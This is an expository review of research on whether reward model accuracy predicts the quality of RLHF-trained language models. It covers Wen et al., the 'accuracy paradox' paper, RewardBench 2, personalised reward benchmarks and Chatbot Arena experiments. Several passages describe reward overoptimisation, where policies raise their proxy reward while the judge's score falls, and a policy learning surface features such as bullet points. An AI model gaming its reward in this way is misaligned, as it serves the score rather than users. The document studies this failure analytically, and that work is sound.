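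Each reward model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gives 90 pairs. For each pair, Wen and colleagues compared the proxy's accuracy with a normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (J(π_proxy) − J(π_0)) / (J(π_gold) − J(π_0))

J is the average gold score of a policy, π_0 is the starting policy, and the other two policies were optimised with identical settings, one against the proxy and one against the gold model. If the gold score starts at 0.2 and rises to 1.0 when optimising against the gold model and to 0.6 when optimising against the proxy, the ratio is 0.5, meaning that optimising against the proxy achieved half the available gain. The paper calls the quantity it is estimating "regret", which normally means a loss, but a higher ratio is better. The ratio is negative if optimising against the proxy made the policy worse, and it can exceed 1 because training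 on the gold score for a limited time is not always the fastest way to raise it.

| How accuracy relates to the ratio | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the policy from the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Accuracy partly predicts policy quality, with an R-squared of 0.57 under best-of-N and 0.41 under PPO. The last row matters most to a developer who picks the most accurate reward model. A value of 1 would mean this choice always gave the best policy, and choosing at random among nine proxies would give about 0.31. Under PPO, picking the most accurate model did about as well as always getting the second-best policy.

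Proxies with nearly equal accuracy kept very different shares of the gain, partly because of how the measures are defined. Accuracy counts agreements between two reward models, so swapping the roles of the gold model and the proxy leaves it unchanged but changes the ratio. Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry in the ratio.

The correlations are less precise than two decimal places suggest, because all 90 pairs come from the same ten reward models. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeat the PPO comparison at several KL penalties. At zero penalty, the setting used in the main experiment, the Spearman correlation is 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment. With a penalty of 0.05 it rises to 0.67, but the mean reciprocal rank falls from 0.52 to 0.40. A penalty can therefore make accuracy better at predicting the overall ranking of the policies while making it worse at identifying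 the best one.

Flipped labels are also a rather artificial way for reward models to differ. When Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data, accuracy predicted the best-of-N results much less well than when they varied the size of the underlying model. They suggest that the reward models trained on different amounts of data were too similar. A developer choosing between late candidates for the same reward model faces much the same problem.

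### Changing the test set

Wen and colleagues used the same ten reward models to study which test data make accuracy a better predictor. Testing each reward model on responses from the policy that it would train lowered the Spearman correlation under best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64, and raised it only slightly under PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65. Given the noise, neither change is strong evidence.

The quality of the responses mattered more. The most predictive pairs for best-of-N compared a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a very good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO pushing the policy further, to where nearly every response is good and the reward model has to distinguish good responses from better ones.

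Matching the test prompts to the intended use helped under best-of-N but not reliably under PPO. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-N results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with the PPO results. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted the PPO results on mathematics better, at 0.31. Under PPO, what the policy learns from one kind of prompt can change its answers to another. Replacing or rewording the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation under PPO, while rewording weakened it less under best-of-N.

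Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With the number of human comparisons held fixed, the extra responses still helped under best-of-N but had no significant advantage under PPO.

Wen and colleagues also calculated what share of a proxy's gain would be real, given its accuracy, if independent noise were its only fault. Their equations reduce to cos²(π · accuracy), where π is the mathematical constant. This share is about a tenth at 60% accuracy, half at 75% and nine tenths at 90%. Some experimental results clearly depart from this curve. When the reward model trained on unflipped labels was used as gold, the gold score hardly fell under best-of-N, but when one trained on 15% flipped labels was used, the score fell for almost every proxy, including some of similar accuracy. Whether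 a given amount of optimisation is too much can therefore depend on which model is the judge.

### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF: When Better Reward Models Don't Yield Better Language Models*. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions using a set of source passages. The dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, has 3,853 training examples and treats relevance, factuality and completeness as separate tasks.

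For each task, Chen and colleagues trained a Longformer-based reward model and saved it at many points in training to get reward models with a range of accuracies. They ran PPO against these and scored the resulting policies with a separate reward model for each task. In all three tasks and for all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy of the training reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
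|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The judges were hardly more accurate than the best of the reward models they were meant to check. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are random, a true difference of ten percentage points between two policies shrinks to a measured difference of four. Errors that are not random could reverse the policies' ranking. The reward models called highly accurate were also right only 69% to 77% of the time, so the experiment did not test a really accurate one.

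Another weakness is that Chen and colleagues found the best policy by taking the highest point on a surface of results that covered many reward models and training lengths. Most of those reward models were not the most accurate, so if the scores are noisy, the highest point will often belong to a less accurate one by chance. The most accurate reward models had also usually trained longer, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how extreme their scores were.

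Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models give more varied rewards, which would fit the theory of reward variance. But the evidence is mixed, because the best reward model gave more varied rewards for relevance and completeness but less varied ones for factuality. Their other explanation is that the most accurate reward models had overfitted, but they leave testing this on unfamiliar data to future work.

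With small models and one dataset, the most accurate checkpoint of a reward model was not the best one to train against, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. Chen and colleagues list the single dataset, the T5 models and the single reward model architecture as limitations. Across wider ranges of reward model quality, Gao and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both found that better reward models gave better policies on average.

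### Replications with newer models

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* repeats Gao's design on short stories with Qwen3, a family of open models. The judge is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes. The proxies have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others give only the verdict. The policies learn by online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and the proxy picks the better one.

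At every size, the reasoning proxies agreed with the judge on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only proxies did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge gave the higher peak rating to the policy trained with the verdict-only proxy. The average gap was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. In five of the eight, the 95% interval for the gap lay above zero.

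The old pattern of rising and falling scores also came back. Late in one run, a policy's rating from its own reasoning proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its rating from the judge fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.)

Another test resembled Chen and colleagues' but used larger models. The researchers saved one reasoning proxy at seven points in its training and trained a policy against each version. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3% accuracy. This makes the narrow reading of the accuracy paradox more credible. It does not show that accuracy is harmful, since larger proxies generally produced better policies, even when the proxy was larger than the policy. The reasoning proxies were trained with reinforcement learning and the other type with supervised fine-tuning, so comparing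 them can't show that reasoning itself caused the difference.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. The direction of the effect has been consistent, but the point at which it begins has varied more. In the Qwen3 experiments, loosening the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point raised the judge's rating over the whole range tested, from a peak of 357 at the tightest setting to 1,122 at the loosest. Those policies apparently had not reached the point where more optimization hurts.

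### How far the gold judge can stand in for people

In mathematics, researchers can check the gold model against correct answers. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) did so with 14 open reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. For each reward model, they fitted Gao's best-of-N curve to the model's own scores and to the true reward, then measured the area between the two curves as a share of the area under the true-reward curve. They did this twice, first using a gold model to determine the true reward and then using checked answers.

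The two versions led to the same advice about how to test a reward model. The original RewardBench pairs a human-written solution with a wrong answer from an early GPT-4 model, and accuracy on such pairs barely predicted overoptimization. For one of the two policies, the R-squared was 0.02 with the gold model as the truth and 0.03 with checked answers. Comparing three correct with three incorrect solutions from a variety of models raised these values to 0.88 and 0.94. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could separate the RewardBench pairs by length alone.

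This is good evidence that a gold model can be an adequate substitute, but Kim and colleagues had an advantage that most developers lack. They worked in a subject where anyone can check the answer, so they could choose as gold the reward model that did best at picking solutions with best-of-64. Developers have no such answer key for choosing a gold model for advice, conversation or fiction.

In the Qwen3 experiments, the researchers took the best policies from two of the eight comparisons and asked a different, larger model which stories were better. The original judge's scores implied that the policies trained with verdict-only proxies would win about 68% of the story comparisons in one case and 82% in the other. With the second judge, they won 17 of 40 (42%) and 25 of 40 (62%). The samples are small and the second judge had different instructions, but in both cases the original figure lies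 outside the 95% interval for the new one. The researchers call this check inconclusive about which policy is better, but it does suggest that the size of the advantage depended heavily on the judge.

The original judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family as the proxies, and may have shared their preferences. In one of the settings where it favored the verdict-only policy, 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line. The judge either did not detect this repetition or did not penalize it. Readers would not object to the line in a single story, but they would notice and dislike the repetition if they used the model every week.

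The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that their simulated design leaves out annotators' mistakes. Annotators sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want, and a proxy that reproduced their labels perfectly would reproduce those mistakes too. In the simulated design the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so this error can't appear, and a larger or more careful gold model would not change that. The design also leaves out anything that depends on a person using the answer, because the prompts come from a fixed dataset and the experiment ends when the gold model has scored the response.

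## Training experiments scored on benchmarks

A simulated judge may miss the same flaws as the reward models it is meant to check, so some researchers score their policies on ordinary benchmarks instead. They use mathematics problems with known answers, programming tasks graded by running tests, and instructions that a script can verify. A policy that has only learned to get high scores from its reward model gains little on these tasks. But the tasks cover only part of what people ask an assistant to do, and several popular benchmarks for open-ended chat still use a language model as the judge.

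For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select responses and 17 to train policies. The reward models' benchmark scores predicted the results of selection far better than the results of training.

### What RewardBench 2 tests

The original RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first benchmark for reward models and became the most widely used. The reward model has to pick the better of two responses, so random guessing scores 50%. RewardBench also reuses prompts from tests that developers run on finished models, so a correlation between its scores and scores on those tests could come partly from the shared prompts.

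RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions people had asked a chatbot, and Malik and colleagues checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some natural and some made on request |
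| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule that a program can check |
| Math | 183 | Incorrect answers |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for refusal |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Incorrect answers to questions with several correct ones |

A typical Ties question is "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one. It earns more if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. Ties is the only domain that measures the size of the gaps between scores, which affects reward variance but not accuracy. The final score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count for as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

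Reward models that do well on the original RewardBench typically score about 20 points lower on the new one. Scores on the two benchmarks agree closely for the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, but less closely for those from other teams. Malik and colleagues suspect that some of those teams tuned their models to the older test.

A reward model is trained from an existing language model, and the choice of that model has a large effect on the reward model's score. With the same combined preference data, the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Base scored 64.9, the best built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of that base, scored 68.2, and the best built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version, scored 72.8. A developer who follows the leaderboard would therefore choose a reward model built on Llama Instruct, but that was a bad choice for training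 Tulu.

### Selecting responses

The 0.87 correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 results comes from responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model that Malik and colleagues chose on purpose. They also tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. These got so many of their 16 responses right that the reward model's choice mattered much less, and results on different downstream tests no longer correlated with each other.

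Using a weak model makes sense for comparing reward models, but it means that 0.87 applies when the reward model has a lot of influence. The relationship should be weaker for a developer whose policy already answers most questions correctly.

Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with the downstream average, and Math predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven downstream tests directly measures the skills these two domains cover. That is a fair defence, but it means a third of the benchmark's overall score has little downstream evidence for or against it.

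### Training policies with PPO

In the second experiment, Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of the 17 reward models. They had trained all 17 themselves and deliberately made three of them bad by flipping preference labels. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks, compared with 60.3 after DPO on the same preference data.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
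|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, with Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama Instruct-based | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, with other preference data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different sets of tests, so their levels are not comparable.)

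In the first row, the nine reward models' scores span almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them span only 1.2. The best policy, at 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. Even the 1.2 points may be mostly noise, because two of the reward models have the same listed starting model, data, learning rate and number of passes over the data, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3.

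According to Malik and colleagues, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) had already found that reward models with different accuracy scores did similarly well in PPO.

The reward model with the lowest score in the first row, 49.8, was also the worst of the nine at picking the best of 16 responses. The policy trained with it still reached 60.2, about average for the group. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theory, because best-of-N selection does not depend on reward variance.

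Malik and colleagues tried several PPO training settings and reported the best intermediate checkpoint, which may make the reward models look more alike than they are. A careful developer would do much the same, but under this method two reward models look equally good if their policies reach the same peak score, even if one policy then collapses and the other remains stable. In the experiments with simulated judges, the differences between reward models were largest late in training, so a developer who can't test many checkpoints may have more reason to care about reward model quality than Malik and colleagues' results suggest.

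The benchmark was more useful for identifying bad reward models. Training with the reward model that scored 6.1 lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0, and training with the one that scored 22.1 left it almost unchanged at 54.2. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF training.

### Range restriction

Correlations usually shrink when a comparison includes only good reward models, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. Suppose that downstream results rise in a straight line with the benchmark score, plus some noise that is equally large at every level. Then

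r² / (1 − r²) = slope² · Var(score) / Var(noise)

For r = 0.87, the left side is about 3.1. In a group of reward models whose scores spread only a third as widely, the variance of the scores is nine times smaller, so the left side falls to 0.35 and r drops to 0.51. The slope and the noise are unchanged, so a one-point gain in score still predicts the same improvement, though the effect is harder to see among the noise.

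Calculating the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result for different subsets of the 17 reward models shows how much the choice matters.

| Reward models compared | Number | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 |
| All except those with flipped labels | 14 | −0.72 |
| Matching lineage and data, including flipped labels | 12 | 0.88 |
| Matching lineage and data, no flipped labels | 9 | −0.26 |

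Removing three deliberately bad reward models reverses the sign of the overall correlation. Range restriction alone can't explain this, because it shrinks a positive correlation towards zero but doesn't make it negative. The −0.72 correlation comes mainly from the mismatched reward models, which had high benchmark scores but trained mediocre policies. The −0.26 correlation is based on only nine reward models and compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.5.

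The relationship also seems not to be linear for the nine matched reward models. PPO results rise steeply up to a benchmark score of about 50 and then level off, so more precise measurements would not restore the correlation above that score.

The 0.88 is reassuring for a developer who wants to avoid a broken reward model. But most developers choose between candidates that all work reasonably well. For them the relevant figure is the −0.26, which gives no reason to prefer a reward model that scores 66 over one that scores 60. Wen and colleagues also used flipped labels to create differences between their reward models, so their correlations are probably higher than a developer comparing well-trained candidates would find.

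### Lineage and preference data

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores all started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They were also the best at selecting responses, yet the policies trained with them gained only 0.4 to 2.3 points from PPO. The nine reward models that shared a lineage with their policy produced an average gain of about 6 points, so using a reward model of a different lineage removed roughly three quarters of the benefit.

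In this experiment, "different lineage" means something quite narrow. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the same pretrained base model and differ only in their post-training. (Malik and colleagues call the reward models that match the policy "on-policy", but the term here concerns where the reward model came from, not who wrote the responses.)

Differences in training data or settings don't explain the loss. One Tulu-based reward model and two Llama-based ones were trained for a single pass on the same combined preference data, with the same learning rate. The Llama-based models scored higher on RewardBench 2 (about 72, compared with 68.0), but the policies trained with them scored lower (54.5 and 55.8, compared with 60.4). Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a smaller KL penalty, and the gap remained. The same pattern appeared on other accuracy benchmarks,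 including the original RewardBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations.

The last row of the PPO table covers two reward models that had the right lineage but were trained only on the Skywork preference collection, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection. The policies trained with them gained 2.9 and 4.4 points. Malik and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difference in prompts, but the two collections also differ in their responses and labels, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the prompts. Reward models trained on both collections did as well as those trained only on Tulu data.

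It is still unclear why lineage matters. Razin and colleagues proved that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, but their proof does not cover lineage. In another experiment, Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that reward models built on the same base model slightly favoured responses from that model or a close relative. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama-like responses instead of better ones. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and such a slight preference may be too weak to account for most of the lost gain.

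The lineage result also needs replication. All 17 runs used the same policy, and Malik and colleagues did not try the reverse pairing of a Llama Instruct policy with a Tulu-based reward model. The Llama-based reward models might give poor results with any policy. The team also used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so their PPO runs did not cover more distant pairs. Rufus-Air was trained with one such pair, a GLM policy and a Qwen-based reward model, and its win rate in creative writing still rose by about 14 points. A mismatch evidently doesn't always prevent large gains, although a matched reward model might have produced even larger ones.

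Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's preference data and training method to their own SFT checkpoint instead of downloading the model itself. Their comparison of Tulu-based and Llama-based reward models supports this advice, and following it requires a training run but no new labels if the data is public. However, data and settings made little difference to the final policy among their nine matched reward models. This limits the value of copying the recipe, and the starting checkpoint may be the important part of the advice.

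### Checking a judge's reasons

Generative reward models give a written assessment as well as a verdict, so researchers can check both. *R-Align* does so and finds that many correct verdicts are reached for bad reasons. In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation and wants support. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but only because that response uses bullet points. A policy trained against that reward model could learn to write bullet points without learning to respond sympathetically.

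To measure this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of responses and then decide whether the reward model's assessment had found the same decisive difference. The fidelity score is the share of pairs for which both the verdict and the reason are right. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B got 74.7% and 74.1% of verdicts right, but their fidelity scores were 30.6 and 44.5. These are the two reward models from the first section whose policies diverged, with the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsing.

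Both measures were compared with the average benchmark score of a Qwen3-8B policy after RLHF. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.366 for label accuracy and 0.947 for fidelity. The policy averaged 53.9 before RLHF. The table shows six of the reward models.

| Reward model | Label accuracy | Fidelity | Policy average after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
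| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

The paper doesn't say how many reward models the correlations cover, and it doesn't give a final policy average for RRM-32B. Adding RRM-32B to these six, with an assumed policy average of about 54.8, reproduces both published correlations, so they almost certainly cover seven reward models.

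Most of the contrast between accuracy and fidelity depends on RRM-32B, the one that collapsed. Without it, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Fidelity has a clearer lead on the other two test sets, with 0.81 against 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.92 against 0.65 on a third set of human preferences, but six reward models are too few to establish differences of that size. The seven accuracies on HelpSteer3 also lie within 3.4 points of one another, so a single unusual result can sharply lower their correlation. The low correlation for accuracy with all seven models is therefore partly another case of range restriction.

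Small differences in fidelity don't seem to predict whether the policy improves either. Training Qwen3-14B on labels lowered its fidelity by 4.4 points, but the policy trained with it got slightly better. The same training raised Qwen3-8B's fidelity slightly, but its policy got slightly worse.

The controlled comparisons are more convincing than the correlations. The researchers trained reward models of both sizes with and without the check on reasons, keeping other settings the same. Adding the check raised the resulting policy's average score by 2.1 points with the smaller reward model and 2.3 with the larger one. This is evidence that rewarding good reasons helps, although it comes from one policy and one set of training prompts.

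The fidelity score also depends heavily on Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. Gemini had the highest fidelity of any model on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, although three other models had higher label accuracy on each, so the score may partly measure whether a reward model reasons like Gemini. The researchers found good agreement between Gemini's matching decisions and human ones (an F1 score of 0.90), but they checked only 53 examples, all from one reward model and one dataset. Anyone who wants to use fidelity to choose a reward model should first check that it still predicts results with a different policy and a different judge.

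### What goes into the average

Average scores also hide which abilities improved. The best policy in *R-Align* gained 7.8 points on average, all from three benchmarks of general conversation. On one of these, Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges the answers, its score rose from 26.5 to 60.2. Its scores on the other five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions, each fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. A user who mainly wants help with code would have seen no improvement from this policy. The score of a policy trained with a weaker reward model fell from 67.6 to 58.3 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

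These losses can be avoided. Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) put RLHF before the other reinforcement learning stages in *Nemotron-Cascade* and report that it improved reasoning as well as chat. They say reasoning improved because RLHF made responses better and less wordy. The whole sequence of stages raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ArenaHard score by 17.9 points and its AIME 2025 score by 7.3, but these gains include the effects of later training on mathematics, so they don't show how much RLHF contributed.

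Preference training may therefore help or harm a given skill, depending on the rest of the training recipe. Average accuracy on preference pairs is a poor predictor of which will happen. A developer who cares about a particular kind of user would learn more from separate benchmark scores than from a correlation with the average.

### Personal preferences

All the experiments so far used the same standard of a good response for every user. The evidence linking reward model accuracy to results is weakest for personalised alignment, which aims to fit the model to individual users.

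Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied reward models that adapt to each user from a small number of past choices. Training a separate policy for every user would cost too much, so they steered a fixed policy with a method called reward-guided decoding. At each step, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the system picks the token v with the highest

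log π(v | text so far) + λ · r_u(v | text so far)

Here r_u is the reward model adapted to user u, and λ sets how strongly it influences the choice. The method relies on the reward model to score unfinished sentences, but the usual accuracy test only measures how well it ranks finished responses.

Rezk and colleagues first tested how accurately the combined score identified a user's preferred response from two existing ones. On a dataset of summaries, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between this accuracy and the reward model's accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the policy. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.31 means the same order for about 65% of pairs, and 0.08 means 54%, where chance would give 50%. With several personalised reward models, the combined score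 was less accurate than the policy on its own.

These correlations don't measure the text the system writes. To evaluate that text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark of researchers' abstracts and titles. The reward model learns to prefer a researcher's real title to the title of a similar paper by someone else. The system then writes a title for a new abstract, and Rezk and colleagues measure how closely it matches the real one, for instance by counting shared words (ROUGE-1).

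An ordinary reward model with no information about the user ranked 85.0% of title pairs correctly, while LoRE, a personalised method, ranked 65.6% correctly. A 7-billion-parameter policy produced titles with almost the same ROUGE-1 score, about 46, whichever of the two steered it. Across all the methods, the rank correlation between reward model accuracy and ROUGE-1 was between −0.11 and −0.15, which is effectively zero.

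A much simpler approach did better. The researchers put the user's most relevant abstracts and titles into the prompt and let the policy write without a reward model. This scored 48.9 with the largest policy. Yet the ordinary reward model scored its own steered titles higher than unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, so a developer who relied on that figure would have reported a near-perfect success.

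Pref-LaMP probably tests personal taste less than intended. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often reject it because it doesn't fit the abstract. That would explain why the reward model with no information about the user did best. A capable policy already writes titles that fit the abstract, so a reward model that has mainly learned to check this fit adds little. Matching the real title is also a narrow measure of success, since the researcher might have been equally happy with different wording. The finding is well supported for steering on this task, but Rezk and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may fail in different ways.

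*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning. Each of its 2,830 questions has a list of things that a particular user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covers the list and another that avoids it. Human annotators scored how well the responses met the user's wishes, giving those that covered the list between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5. The most accurate reward model reached only 75.9% in its best subject area.

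To test whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts results, Ma and colleagues used each reward model for best-of-16 selection and for PPO, with a policy of only half a billion parameters. Another language model checked the responses against the users' lists. The Spearman rank correlation with accuracy was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for two older benchmarks of personal preference were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues describe their own benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy.

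The evidence does not support that description. Each correlation is based on only six reward models, and if accuracy had no relation to the results, chance would produce a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on roughly a thousand questions per subject area. But more questions only make the six points more precise and can't make up for the small number of reward models.

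These reward models also received only the question and the response, with no information about the user. They could do better than chance only where a user's wishes overlapped with what most people want, or where the rejected response was worse in general. Annotators rated the rejected responses somewhat lower for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reward models that adapt to individual users. Even for general-purpose reward models, it would take about 30 of them to statistically distinguish a correlation of 0.37 from zero, five times as many as Ma and colleagues compared.

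## Training experiments judged by people

Benchmarks and simulated judges do not show whether people prefer a policy trained with a better reward model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected human votes to find out. They trained a separate copy of one language model with each of nine reward models and put the trained copies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Then they checked which of the reward models' test scores had predicted the votes. They call the resulting benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations.

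### Nine reward models, one policy

All nine runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Chatbot Arena users had written 7,000 of the prompts, and the rest came from two benchmarks. Each reward model scored all 128,000 responses. For every prompt, the reward model's top-scoring response became the "chosen" one, and a response from a random place in its ranking became the "rejected" one. The random places were the same for all nine reward models, so the datasets differed only because the reward models ranked the responses differently. DPO then produced one policy from each dataset.

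For six days in September 2024, visitors compared these policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models. About 6,100 people cast 12,190 votes, and they saw the models' names only after voting. Frick and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes to get an Arena Score for each model. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

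The table also shows how each reward model performed beforehand on 16,038 older Arena votes between 20 well-known models. Accuracy excludes ties, and the Spearman rank correlation compares the reward model's ranking of the 20 models with the voters' ranking.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on votes | Rank correlation over 20 models | Arena Score of the policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
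| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | | | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
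| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The best policy gained 38 points over the starting 8B model, which is a win rate of about 55% against it. The unmodified Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is nearly nine times as large, scored 1228, only 50 points above the 8B model. On this scale, the best policy closed about three quarters of the gap between the two.

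Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a difference between two scores needs to be around 13 points to be meaningful. Four of the policies clearly beat the starting model. The ArmoRM policy's lead of 11 points falls just short, and the remaining four are indistinguishable from the starting model. Within the top four, only the gap between first and fourth exceeds the margin. Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, so a developer choosing from the same list had a good chance of training a policy that voters wouldn't notice was any better.

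The size of the reward model did not predict the policy's score. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, trained the lowest-scoring policy. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B scored 31 points higher than the one trained with InternLM2-20B, well outside the margin of error. Gao and colleagues found an advantage for larger proxy reward models, but theirs differed only in size, while reward models from different companies differ in other ways too.

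Lineage doesn't explain the order either. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B brought no gain even though it belongs to the same family as the policy, while InternLM2-7B, from another family, brought a clear gain. Malik and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with PPO. This counterexample is a reason not to treat lineage as a general rule, though it doesn't overturn their finding, since it is a single case under a different algorithm.

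### Which measures predicted the votes

Of the measures Frick and colleagues took from the older votes, plain accuracy predicted the Arena Scores best. The rank correlation over models predicted almost nothing. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B shows how the two can come apart, since it had the lowest accuracy of the nine and the best ordering of the 20 models. Each of those models appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so a reward model that is only slightly better than a coin flip on single pairs can still order the models well once its errors average out. In the DPO data both responses came from the same Llama model, and knowing which models are good is no help there. (For choosing between finished models, the rank correlation may well be the better measure.)

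The benchmark also has a part with checkable answers, in which reward models must tell correct responses from incorrect ones by the same model. Scores on this part predicted the votes less well on the whole. Mathematics was the most predictive subject. In the published tables, accuracy at recognising correct answers to problems from the MATH benchmark correlates at 0.75 with the Arena Scores, slightly above the 0.71 for accuracy on the votes themselves. This is a bit surprising, because voters asked about all sorts of things.

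Frick and colleagues then split the older votes into six categories, such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts, and put the categories on a common scale. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average score did, and for accuracy the correlation peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak. A simpler mechanism would also explain the result. A reward model that misjudges code mislabels the coding pairs, and the policy learns directly from those labels.

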